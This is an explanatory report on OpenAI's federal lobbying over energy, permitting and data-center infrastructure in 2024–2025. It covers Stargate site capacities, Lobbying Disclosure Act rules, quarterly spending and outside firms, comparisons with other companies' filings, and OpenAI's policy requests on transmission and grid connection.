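# OpenAI's federal lobbying on energy, permitting and data-center infrastructure, 2024–2025

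## Stargate's demand for power and the law on lobbying disclosure

OpenAI built up a lobbying operation in Washington in 2024 and 2025, while it was planning data centers that need as much electricity as large cities. Part of the lobbying concerned energy, permits and infrastructure, and the public can follow it in two kinds of record. The first is the reports that lobbyists file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995. OpenAI's reports show spending in the low millions of dollars a year and describe each subject in a few words. The second is the company's letters and policy papers, such as its Economic Blueprint of January 2025, which contain its detailed requests. The two records differ largely because of the law, and OpenAI had so much to ask for because of the size of its building programme.

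### From a White House meeting to Stargate

Large AI models run on many thousands of specialised chips in one place, and the available electricity limits how many chips a site can hold. Developers therefore measure data centers in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It can power about 750,000 American homes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead of schedule*. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the city of San Diego's average use as about 0.8 GW. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements.

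On 12 September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attended a White House meeting on how to power data centers. The White House (2024) listed twelve participants from industry, including the heads of Nvidia, Anthropic and the power companies Exelon and AES. The secretaries of energy and commerce and President Biden's national security adviser also attended. That day the administration announced a task force on data-center infrastructure and a Department of Energy team to help developers use federal loans, grants and tax credits. It also said that the Permitting Council, which coordinates federal reviews of large projects, would set timelines for agency decisions. The administration was thus addressing permits and federal finance, the two main subjects of OpenAI's later requests, before the company had published any of its infrastructure papers.

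Later that month Bloomberg News reported that OpenAI had given officials a document arguing for 5 GW data centers in several states. Each would draw about as much power as 3.75 million homes. Nobody has built one yet. In November 2026 the largest operating AI data center on Epoch AI's list was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1.04 GW for its computing hardware.

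On 21 January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, $100 billion of it immediately (*Announcing The Stargate Project*, 2025). The first equity funders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the investment firm MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Construction had already begun in Texas. The announcement gave no figure for power, though OpenAI has since described the January commitment as $500 billion and 10 GW.

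OpenAI and its partners named five more Stargate sites in September 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). A month later Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) that six sites brought Stargate to nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and over $400 billion of investment over three years (Lehane, 2025). The "nearly 7 gigawatts" in the September announcement also included projects with the cloud company CoreWeave, so the six sites alone may have come to less.

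Far less capacity was running. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two began operating around 1 November, giving the campus 0.824 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, which covers only the computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment bring the planned total to about 1.2 GW.

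The other sites are behind it. No power was online at the site in Shackelford County, Texas, in July 2026, and Epoch AI expects the first building to operate in August 2027 (*OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*). The New Mexico campus was still under construction in September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. The Wisconsin campus should reach 902 MW of IT power and the Michigan campus 988 MW in late 2028, according to projections in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*. The planned totals below include cooling and come from Epoch AI's April 2026 survey, *OpenAI Stargate*.

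| Site | Planned total (GW) | Power source | Latest known status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | On-site gas and grid | Operating (November) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | On-site gas | Under construction (November) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | On-site gas | Under construction (September) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | On-site, type unknown | Under construction (April) |
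| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Grid | Under construction (May) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Grid | Under construction (May) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Grid | Some land cleared (April) |

The seven sites total more than 9 GW, and Abilene accounts for about an eighth of that. OpenAI's milestones look much more advanced because they count contracts. The company had passed its 10 GW goal by April 2026, three years early, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) specified that the goal was met through signed contracts, and that Stargate had become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data-center plans. Two of the ten gigawatts came from Amazon, which was not part of the original venture.

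OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW and moved the additional capacity elsewhere. In January 2026, OpenAI and SoftBank each agreed to invest $500 million in SB Energy, the SoftBank company building the Milam County site, and OpenAI signed a 1.2 GW lease with the company (OpenAI, 2026). Deutscher (2026) reported that by August OpenAI had agreed to lease a single 10 GW campus from SB Energy, as large as the entire original Stargate commitment.

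### What a site needs before it can run

A developer has to secure land, environmental permits, a source of power, a connection to the grid and often new high-voltage transmission lines to carry electricity between regions. These steps have a logical order but overlap in practice. Workers began clearing land in Shackelford County in August 2025, but Texas did not approve most of the campus's power plant until November 2026.

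Counties and towns control zoning on private land, often negotiate tax terms, and can refuse a project. Doña Ana County officials approved the New Mexico campus in September 2025 after months of local opposition, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. Lordstown has banned future data centers. A federal agency has authority over land use only if the company wants to build on federal property.

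**Environmental permits.** Both federal and state agencies regulate a data center's environmental effects. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their own decisions, so it applies to a data center only if the project involves a lease of federal land, a federal loan or grant, or a federal permit. A privately financed campus on private land may avoid NEPA review. The Clean Air Act applies to more sites, because gas plants and backup generators emit pollutants. The federal Environmental Protection Agency sets the main rules, and state agencies issue most of the permits. Michael Thomas (2026), in the Cleanview newsletter, described the largest air permit for a Stargate site so far: 620 gas engines with 2,582 MW of capacity for Shackelford County. The earlier permit, for 709 MW, had covered less than half of what the campus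 needs. If construction fills wetlands or streams, the developer also needs a Clean Water Act permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and the state must either certify that the work meets its water standards or waive its right to do so.

A developer can generate electricity on site or buy it from a utility, whose rates and plants a state commission usually oversees. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will burn gas on site to avoid long waits for a grid connection. Epoch AI expects such choices to save time but raise costs.

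**Interconnection.** Before a power plant or a very large user connects to the grid, the utility or grid operator studies how the connection will affect the system and what upgrades it requires. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) writes the rules for power plants that join the interstate transmission system, while large users have traditionally dealt with their utility under state rules. In October 2025 the Department of Energy urged FERC to take over and standardise the connection of large users, a move Lehane welcomed in his letter. Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside FERC's authority, so a federal rule would probably do little for the three Texas sites. In January 2026 OpenAI promised to pay for the upgrades its sites require.

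States approve the routes of most new transmission lines, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates what their owners may charge. FERC can overrule or bypass a state only in corridors that the Department of Energy has designated. A line that crosses federal land also needs federal approval, which requires a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. OpenAI's Chris Lehane cited the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line in the Midwest, which took 13 years to complete.

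For any single campus, a county board or a state air regulator may matter more than anyone in Washington. Federal policy matters to a company that wants to build many campuses at once, because it sets the rules behind state air permits, many of the rules for connecting to the grid, the terms for using federal land, and the supply of federal loans and tax credits. OpenAI's policy paper *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) framed the problem nationally, contrasting the 429 GW of generating capacity that China added in 2024 with slow American permitting. The paper is advocacy, and national capacity additions reveal little about how quickly one Texas county can get power.

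### What lobbyists must disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers paid lobbying of Congress and the executive branch. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House administer the filings. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives their joint interpretation of the Act, but it does not have the force of law. The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the Act.

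The disclosure rules depend on the "lobbying contact", which is an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, regulations, nominations or federal programmes, including the award of federal loans and permits. Covered officials are members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, senior appointees, political aides and high-ranking military officers. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not covered, so a company can discuss a permit with an agency's career reviewers without making a lobbying contact.

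A person counts as a lobbyist for a client if they make more than one lobbying contact and, over any three months, spend at least 20 percent of their time working for that client on lobbying. An organisation with such an employee must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An outside firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Both dollar thresholds took effect in January 2025 and were slightly lower in 2024. Registration is due within 45 days. OpenAI lobbies through both its own employees and outside firms, so its activity is spread over several sets of filings.

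The registration form, LD-1, identifies the client, the lobbyists and the general subjects they expect to work on. It also lists any covered government post that a lobbyist held in the previous 20 years, and certain affiliates and foreign owners. The filer then submits a quarterly report, LD-2, which is due 20 days after the quarter ends. For each broad subject, the filer enters a three-letter issue code, such as ENG for Energy/Nuclear, and describes the specific issues. The filer also names the lobbyists who worked on those issues and the houses of Congress and federal agencies they contacted, but not the individual officials.

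Filers are supposed to describe the issues they lobbied on specifically. If the lobbying concerned a bill, they must give its number, but the number alone is not enough, because many bills are long and a client may care about one clause. The U.S. House of Representatives guidance requires information that is "adequate, standing alone, to inform the public" of the specific issue. Its model entry, for a client interested in military clean-up money, cites the defense appropriations bill, the relevant title and "all provisions relating to environmental restoration". An entry such as "cloud computing and infrastructure" gives little detail by that standard.

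The law requires filers to name the issue they lobbied on, but not the side they took. Even the model entry doesn't show whether the client wanted more or less money for clean-up. Filers also don't have to divide their spending by issue. An LD-2 gives one good-faith estimate for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. If a company lists energy, copyright and AI safety in the same report, readers can't work out how much of the total went to energy.

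A company with its own lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in its reported total, so adding those firms' reported income to the company's figure counts the same money twice. The company must also include the cost of lobbying by people who are not lobbyists under the 20 percent test. In the guidance's example, a chief executive flies to Washington to see a covered official. The company includes the ticket and a share of the executive's salary in its total, but the issue section covers only the work of listed lobbyists. Altman's conversations at the White House, if they counted as lobbying, could therefore have added to OpenAI's reported spending without adding any mention of power supply to the issue section.

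### What can stay out of the reports

The statute excludes a long list of communications from the definition of a lobbying contact, in section 1602(8)(B) of title 2 of the US Code. Several of them fit the way companies usually argue about infrastructure policy:

- replies to a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that asks for public comment, if the reply goes to the official whom the notice designates;
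- written comments and other statements on the record of a public proceeding, which include most filings in a FERC rulemaking;
- testimony to a congressional committee, and statements that a company submits for the public record of a hearing;
- written answers to a covered official's request for specific information;
- speeches, articles and other material that the speaker or author makes available to the public.

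Most of these communications are already public, so disclosing them again would add little, but exempting them keeps a company's most detailed statements of what it wants out of the lobbying database. OpenAI's March 2025 submission to OSTP on the government's AI Action Plan is clearly exempt because it answered a Federal Register notice. The Economic Blueprint is a public document. Lehane's October 2025 letter went to Michael Kratsios, who is a covered official as head of OSTP, so it would fall within the definition unless an exception applied. The last exception on the list plausibly applies, because OpenAI published the letter and marked it as approved for public dissemination.

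An exempt communication still counts as lobbying activity if it supports a lobbying contact, and its cost then goes in the quarterly total. If an OpenAI lobbyist took the October letter to a senator's office and argued for the tax credit in it, the meeting would be a lobbying contact and its subject would go in the next LD-2. The letter alone is not proof that such a meeting took place.

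## What the lobbying reports for 2024 and 2025 disclose

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and $2.99 million in 2025. The quarterly figures below come from its LD-2 reports, as compiled in Ithildin's *OpenAI*, an anonymous online dossier on the company's political and financial ties.

| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $340,000 | $560,000 |
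| April to June | $480,000 | $620,000 |
| July to September | $430,000 | $920,000 |
| October to December | $510,000 | $890,000 |
| Year | $1,760,000 | $2,990,000 |

OpenAI spent $2.99 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, by the campaign group Issue One. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives $560,000 for the first quarter. Legis1, a website that profiles lobbying clients, gives $920,000 for the third, and OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) gives $890,000 for the fourth, which leaves $620,000 for the second. These amounts match the 2025 figures in the anonymous Ithildin dossier. The evidence for 2024 is weaker. Issue One calculated that spending grew by roughly 70 percent in 2025, which is consistent with a 2024 total of $1.76 million, but the dossier is the only source for the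 2024 quarterly figures.

The largest increase came in the third quarter of 2025, when spending rose by almost half. The reports don't show how much OpenAI spent on each issue. The increase may reflect lobbying related to the five additional Stargate sites OpenAI announced in September, or lobbying on copyright, which its reports regularly list. In July, members of both parties attacked AI companies' use of copyrighted work at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing.

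### Lobbyists and outside firms

Four OpenAI employees lobbied for the company in late 2025. All four came from posts in Congress, none of them on an energy committee. According to Legis1, Chan Park had been general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Matt Rimkunas deputy chief of staff to Senator Lindsey Graham, Justin Oswald chief of staff to Representative Grace Meng, and Meghan Dorn an aide on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

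OpenAI also paid five outside firms. The fees below cover late 2023 to the end of 2025 and come from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on government.

| Firm | Start of work | Fees to end of 2025 | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA Piper | October 2023 | $590,000 | Proposals and oversight affecting AI development |
| Akin Gump | November 2023 | $640,000 | AI legislation and regulation |
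| Hogan Lovells | January 2024 | $20,000 | AI research and deployment |
| Miller Strategies | November 2024 | $680,000 | General issues of AI research and deployment |
| Mercury Public Affairs | 2025 | $120,000 | AI policy |

OpenAI's early lobbying hires were consistent with concern about AI regulation. Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) lists Ed Pagano, President Obama's former liaison to the Senate, and Reginald Babin, a former chief counsel to Senator Chuck Schumer, among the firm's lobbyists. Tony Samp, a former adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, led the work at DLA Piper. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* links that engagement to four bills on AI research, AI risk management, AI accountability and deceptive AI content in elections, including Heinrich's own CREATE AI Act. Hogan Lovells' *Lobbying Registration* (2024) lists one lobbyist, the former Republican senator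 Norm Coleman.

Miller Strategies' registration to lobby for OpenAI took effect on 11 November 2024, six days after the presidential election and two days before OpenAI published its Infrastructure Blueprint. One of the firm's two lobbyists, Jonathan Hiler, had been Vice President Mike Pence's director of legislative affairs. Within 14 months, the firm became OpenAI's best-paid outside lobbyist. It is the only one whose registration is known to list an energy issue code.

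### Counting the same money twice

If OpenAI followed the rule on outside fees, its $2.99 million for 2025 includes every payment to these firms that year. The fourth-quarter report doesn't show whether it did, but the amounts are compatible with it. The five firms received $2.05 million up to the end of 2025, and OpenAI reported $5.01 million for the same period, so the fees would make up about two fifths of the total. The remaining $2.96 million would have to cover in-house salaries and other costs over nine quarters, which is plausible for a team of this size. Fees above OpenAI's own total in any quarter would have suggested an omission, but nothing in the published figures suggests one.

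Several published totals are higher than OpenAI's own. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* cited two from the Financial Times. The news organisation NOTUS reported another in *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress, Trump*, by Larreal, Dayak and Lozada.

| Published by | Period | Published total | OpenAI's own reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
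| Financial Times | 2023 | $380,000 | $260,000 | $120,000 |
| Financial Times | January to June 2025 | $1.8 million | $1.18 million | $620,000 |
| Legis1 | Late 2023 to September 2025 | $5.33 million | $4.12 million | $1.21 million |
| NOTUS | October to December 2025 | Over $1 million | $890,000 | Over $110,000 |
| Ithildin | Late 2023 to December 2025 | $6.95 million | $5.01 million | $1.94 million |

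Outside lobbying firms' fees would explain all five differences. Ithildin lists the fees it adds, which total $1.94 million: $590,000 for DLA Piper, $670,000 for Akin Gump and $680,000 for Miller Strategies. For the first half of 2025, the dossier's ranges for these firms' quarterly fees imply a total between $420,000 and $640,000, and the Financial Times gap of about $620,000 falls within that range.

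Legis1's total of $5.33 million equals the sum of OpenAI's own $4.12 million, the $600,000 Legis1 lists for DLA Piper, the $590,000 it lists for Akin Gump, and Hogan Lovells' $20,000. The total excludes Miller Strategies, probably because that firm registered its client as "OpenAI", while the other three used the operating company's full name, "OpenAI OpCo, LLC". A database that groups filings by client name would treat these as two clients. A search for only the full name will miss Miller Strategies, the one outside firm with an energy code.

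The firm-by-firm figures are also inconsistent. Legis1's total for DLA Piper in September 2025 is higher than the Revolving Door Project's total three months later, and the sources disagree by $30,000 on Akin Gump. These differences are small compared with the gap between $5.01 million and $6.95 million. Under the disclosure rules, the lower figure is the right measure of what OpenAI spent.

### Where energy and infrastructure appear

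The clearest reference to energy is the Energy/Nuclear (ENG) issue code in Miller Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2024). The firm also selected the codes for science and technology (SCI), the computer industry (CPI), and copyright and patents (CPT). Akin Gump and Hogan Lovells did not select ENG when they registered. Miller's full description of its specific issues, "General issues related to artificial intelligence research and deployment," does not mention power plants.

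Miller kept the Energy/Nuclear code in all seven of its filings for OpenAI, from the registration to the report for the first quarter of 2026, according to Legilist, a database of lobbying records. Firms are supposed to list on the quarterly form the areas in which they actually lobbied during the period, so at face value Miller lobbied on energy for OpenAI in six consecutive quarters. But the same four codes appear in all seven filings, as one would also expect if the firm had copied its registration forward each time. The code is evidence that energy was within the scope of Miller's work, but weak evidence of how much of that work concerned energy.

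Akin Gump's filings moved towards infrastructure later. The firm registered in 2023 to lobby only on "Legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence." By the first quarter of 2026, it was also lobbying on data centers and workforce development, according to the Revolving Door Project. The change may have come a quarter earlier. Larreal and colleagues quoted "data centers and small business competitiveness" from OpenAI's disclosures for the fourth quarter of 2025. That phrase is not in the company's own report, so it must come from an outside firm, most likely Akin Gump.

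OpenAI's own wording is "cloud computing and infrastructure". In the fourth-quarter report it appears under two of the three codes:

| Code | Specific issues | Offices contacted |
|---|---|---|
| CPI | AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright | Senate, House, White House Office |
| CPT | AI, copyright | Senate, House |
| SCI | AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy | Senate, House, White House Office, Commerce, Labor |

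The lobbying report doesn't specify what "infrastructure" means. It could mean gigawatt data-center campuses and the power lines that feed them, computing services that the government buys, or the security of servers. Stargate is probably a good reason to favor the first meaning.

The list of offices isn't much help either. It leaves out the Energy Department, FERC, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Interior Department, which manages much of the federal land a developer might want. It includes the Commerce Department, but OpenAI had named Commerce in every report since 2023, according to Ithildin. OpenAI may have had other contact with the missing agencies, because the list covers only registered lobbyists' work with covered officials. Altman, for example, is not one of the company's listed lobbyists. According to the Revolving Door Project, he pressed policymakers on the need for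 investment in AI at a closed-door policy summit that OpenAI held in Washington on 30 January 2025, which Interior Secretary Doug Burgum attended.

OpenAI's fourth-quarter report doesn't mention transmission, permitting or energy legislation, and neither do the registrations of Akin Gump, Hogan Lovells and Miller Strategies. Coverage of OpenAI's other 2024 and 2025 federal filings by ProPublica, Legis1, NOTUS and the Revolving Door Project doesn't mention them either. The bills that these sources do name concern AI and copyright. Ithildin's summary of OpenAI's lobbying mentions "energy/data centers" but doesn't link the phrase to a particular filing.

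### A permitting letter in the same quarter

In *Support for H.R. 4776* (2025), a letter written on 20 November, OpenAI asked the leaders of the House Natural Resources Committee to advance a bill to speed up federal environmental reviews. Park signed the letter as head of US and Canada policy and is also one of the four lobbyists listed in OpenAI's fourth-quarter report. That report contains no bill numbers, although the letter was sent during the quarter it covers.

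OpenAI has named bills in other quarters. Its report for the last quarter of 2024 cited S. 2770, a bill on deceptive AI content in elections, according to Ithildin.

The simplest explanation is that the letter did not have to be reported. Park submitted it as a statement for the record of a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The exemption for hearing statements may not strictly apply, because a markup is not quite a hearing. The exemption for public material may also cover the letter, because it is in the House's online document repository. Although the statement is public, each page has the footer "OpenAI confidential and proprietary", which may be left over from a template.

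An exemption for the letter would not cover private conversations about the bill. If Park or a colleague also discussed the bill with committee staff, the report should have given its number. If an outside firm had those conversations, that firm should have reported the subject, and Miller's general wording would not have revealed it either. There may have been no such conversations. OpenAI took a public position on permitting in the letter but did not name permitting in the lobbying it reported, which is compatible with full compliance.

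Lehane's October letter to OSTP does not appear in the report either. OpenAI listed contacts with the "White House Office" that quarter but did not select OSTP, which is a separate entry on the form.

### How Oracle, Anthropic and Meta report

Oracle, a Stargate partner, has an interest in many of the same power plants and permits as OpenAI, and its filings are far more informative. Oracle's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the first quarter of 2026, uses 15 issue codes. Under the energy code, Oracle listed "power generation for Artificial Intelligence data centers" and a pledge to protect electricity customers from higher rates, and it named the Energy Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy among its contacts. Under the computer-industry code, it cited Executive Order 14318, on faster federal permitting of data centers, by number and title. A separate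 environmental entry covers AI data centers and names the Environmental Protection Agency.

Larreal and colleagues found that Oracle had already used the same phrase about power generation in its disclosures for the fourth quarter of 2025, when it spent more than $2 million on lobbying. Oracle reported lobbying on electricity for AI data centers that quarter, while OpenAI, its Stargate partner, reported lobbying on "infrastructure".

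Oracle has long experience in Washington and a much wider range of business before the government, so some of the difference is to be expected. Anthropic is closer to OpenAI in age and business. In the first quarter of 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic listed energy infrastructure and permitting among its subjects, while OpenAI again listed cloud computing and infrastructure. A young AI company can evidently be more specific without much difficulty. But another line in Oracle's report, "Issues related to data centers", is hardly more specific than OpenAI's wording, and neither Oracle's nor Anthropic's entry on permitting shows what the company wanted changed.

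The amount of detail in the companies' lobbying reports doesn't track their spending. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI. Meta, which also builds very large data centers, spent a record $26.29 million that year, almost nine times as much as OpenAI, and employed 89 lobbyists, by Issue One's count. Much of Meta's lobbying concerned other matters, such as child safety and privacy, so the ratio is weak evidence of which company lobbied harder on energy. OpenAI's lobbying operation was growing quickly but was still small compared with those of the established technology companies.

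### Spending in 2026

OpenAI spent $1.02 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.2 million in the second, each a company record at the time. The half-year total of $2.22 million was 88 percent higher than a year earlier and exceeded its spending for all of 2024. In April, Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) described hires from Meta, TikTok and Google, and linked the expansion partly to fights over data centers and energy use.

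OpenAI's descriptions of its lobbying did not expand as its lobbying budget grew. For the second quarter, it disclosed lobbying on copyright, cybersecurity, privacy, and cloud computing and infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta listed energy infrastructure that quarter and spent $5.99 million, about five times as much as OpenAI, down from nearly nine times in 2025.

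The watchdog group POGO counted about $7.5 million in lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together in the third quarter, the latest with published disclosures, up 22 percent from the second (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). That increase implies a second-quarter total of roughly $6.1 million, but the three companies' own figures for that quarter add up to $4.42 million (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). POGO probably added outside firms' income. If so, its $7.5 million isn't comparable with the quarterly figures that OpenAI reports for itself.

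## Requests on permitting, power lines and federal land

OpenAI published blueprints with energy proposals in November 2024 and January 2025, and followed them with letters and papers throughout 2025. Its early requests were broad, but by October 2025 it was naming individual statutes, agencies and procedures.

### What changed between the two blueprints

OpenAI (2024) began its four-page Infrastructure Blueprint of 13 November by proposing AI Economic Zones, which state and federal governments would create together. States would receive incentives to speed up permits, making it easier for developers to build solar arrays and wind farms and restart idle nuclear reactors. A state that subsidised a project could require that its public universities receive a share of the computing power.

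OpenAI did not specify the incentives, which permits would move faster or who would choose the zones. It also did not say whether the zones would loosen environmental standards or only speed up decisions. States can speed up their own air permits but cannot shorten federal reviews, so the zones would need action by Congress or federal agencies.

OpenAI also proposed a more ambitious National Transmission Highway Act, modelled on the 1956 law behind the interstate highways, to cover power lines, fiber-optic cable and gas pipelines. It would provide new federal authority and money to speed up planning, permitting and payment. As evidence of need, the company cited backlogs of roughly 700 GW of solar, 400 GW of storage and 200 GW of wind power. Together these exceed existing US generating capacity, which OpenAI later put at 1,251 GW. But developers abandon most of the projects in these queues,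 so new lines would release far less power than that total.

The comparison with highways also leaves out funding, which is the hard part. The federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of the interstates, which gave states a strong reason to cooperate. OpenAI proposed no budget and did not propose how to divide the cost among taxpayers, electricity customers and data-center developers.

The company also wanted to use the Navy's experience with about 100 small reactors to help build civilian ones. The proposal could have meant sharing staff, training or designs. Designs would be the hardest to share, because they are largely secret and naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium.

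OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America*, on 13 January 2025. The last three pages cover infrastructure and repeat most of the November ideas in shorter form.

| November 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI Economic Zones | Kept, with local governments and industry as partners |
| Computing power for universities, as an option for states that give subsidies | Now a separate proposal, and a requirement for AI companies |
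| National Transmission Highway Act | Renamed "National AI Infrastructure Highway", with no mention of an act or of gas pipelines |
| Navy nuclear expertise | Dropped in favor of general support for fission and fusion |
| North American Compact for AI | Widened to US allies and partners, with common security standards |
| Government backstops for investors | Kept |

*Star-Spangled AI* (2025), a review by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Economic Blueprint's patriotic and free-market language as an attempt to woo the incoming Trump administration. The group found none of the proposals particularly novel, but it counted the zones among the Blueprint's three most important ideas.

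### Data centers on federal land

On 14 January 2025, the day after the Economic Blueprint came out, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to look for federal sites that private companies could lease for large AI data centers. Neither blueprint had asked for federal land. In April, under President Trump, the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites and asked companies what they would need in order to build there.

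Park (2025) replied for OpenAI on 7 May that a site should have at least 300 buildable acres, stable ground, industrial quantities of water, good transport links and skilled workers nearby. Park did not promise that OpenAI would build on federal land. The company would first consider whether the government's terms offered faster permits for power plants and quicker access to equipment or the grid.

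Park also asked for faster reviews, on federal land and elsewhere, through:

- categorical exclusions, which let an agency skip a detailed review for a type of project that normally has no significant environmental effect;
- programmatic reviews, in which an agency studies a type of project once and reuses the analysis at each site;
- "shot clocks", or fixed deadlines for assessments;
- emergency exemptions where circumstances justified them.

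An agency would find it hard to justify a categorical exclusion for a gigawatt campus with its own gas plant, because the campus's emissions and water use may well be significant. It could more easily justify one for a short power line or a building on developed land. Park did not distinguish between these cases, or say how long the deadlines should be or what should happen if they were missed.

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14318, on data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand. He told agencies to identify or create categorical exclusions for these projects and to offer suitable federal land, and he revoked Biden's January order. The next day the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

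### Waivers, equipment and a national target

Representative Julie Fedorchak, who launched a House working group on AI and energy, asked for outside advice in March 2025. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Inside OpenAI's wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025), Park recommended a mix of gas, nuclear, renewable and geothermal power, and more efficient permitting for transmission lines. Park also repeated the company's support for AI Economic Zones.

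OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (June 2025) gives the company's fullest account of the zones. They would speed up permits for substations and transmission lines as well as power plants, and would support apprenticeships, schools and emergency services. They could also speed up NEPA approvals through "national security waivers". A waiver could go much further than a deadline, which still requires an agency to complete its review. A full waiver would leave the public with no review to read or contest. OpenAI did not explain how far its waivers would go.

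Both blueprints include wind farms among the projects that zones would accelerate, but Park in May and OpenAI in June named only solar arrays and nuclear reactors as types of generation. The most likely explanation is that Trump, a longtime opponent of wind power, had taken office since the blueprints came out.

In September OpenAI proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make suppliers fill certain orders first. Data centers would get priority for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear. Other buyers would have to wait longer until factories expanded.

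The letter of 27 October to OSTP contains the most detailed requests. In it, Lehane asked the government to aim for 100 GW of new generating capacity a year, about twice the 51 GW that the country added in 2024 and ten times the original Stargate commitment. The target was meant to cover ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of old plants as well as AI, but Lehane gave no breakdown. The electricity supplied would also depend on the type of plant. At the average output of American plants, 100 GW of solar capacity would supply about 25 GW, and the same capacity of nuclear more than 90 GW.

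On transmission, Lehane dropped the highway comparison and turned to existing legal tools. He said FERC should do more to coordinate lines between regions and divide their costs among them, and Congress should expand FERC's limited power to approve a line over a state's objections. The argument for a federal override is that a state that gets the towers but little of the electricity has a strong reason to refuse.

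The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that much of the congressional interest in transmission permitting concerns issues other than permits, including planning and cost allocation (who pays for a line). Lehane wanted costs distributed fairly but proposed no formula.

The requests on air pollution may matter more to the first Stargate sites, because campuses that burn gas on site, such as the one in Shackelford County, need air permits even where NEPA does not apply. Lehane wanted a faster route through New Source Review, the permit process for large new sources of air pollution, for "reliability-critical projects". He also wanted uniform rules for data centers' backup generators. He did not define "reliability-critical", and a plant that serves a single data center may not be critical to the reliability of anyone else's power.

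### Connecting before the upgrades are complete

On 23 October 2025, four days before Lehane's letter, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write standard rules for connecting large users to the transmission system. Lehane suggested that FERC build on "connect and manage", a practice the Texas grid operator applies mainly to power plants. The plants can connect before every upgrade is complete but must cut their output when lines are full. Lehane wanted similar treatment for data centers that can cut their demand.

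Suppose the lines into an area can carry 1,000 MW, and existing customers use at most 900 MW. A new data center wants 300 MW. To guarantee it full power at all hours, the utility would first have to add 200 MW of line capacity, which could take years. Under connect and manage, the data center starts now. It runs at full power whenever other customers use 700 MW or less, and cuts its use to 100 MW when they reach 900 MW.

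If the other customers' demand exceeds 700 MW for 200 hours a year, and the data center's power is cut by an average of 100 MW in those hours, the data center loses 20,000 megawatt-hours. That is under 1 percent of the roughly 2.6 million it would use in a year at full power. With 2,000 such hours, the loss would be nearly 8 percent, and much of it would probably fall on consecutive hot afternoons.

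The data center in this example must also be able to cut its power use by two thirds at short notice. OpenAI wrote in September that it already used systems that could take training runs offline on short notice. Interrupting a service that answers users' questions is harder, although backup generators or spare capacity elsewhere could help. Lehane did not suggest a maximum number of hours for these cuts or a penalty for a data center that failed to make them.

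On 18 December 2025, FERC ruled on a related question, ordering PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., to offer new kinds of service to large users located beside power plants. One, similar to Lehane's idea, is an interim service that PJM can interrupt until the necessary upgrades are complete. But FERC had opened that case in February, eight months before the letter, and the order did not settle the national rules that Wright wanted.

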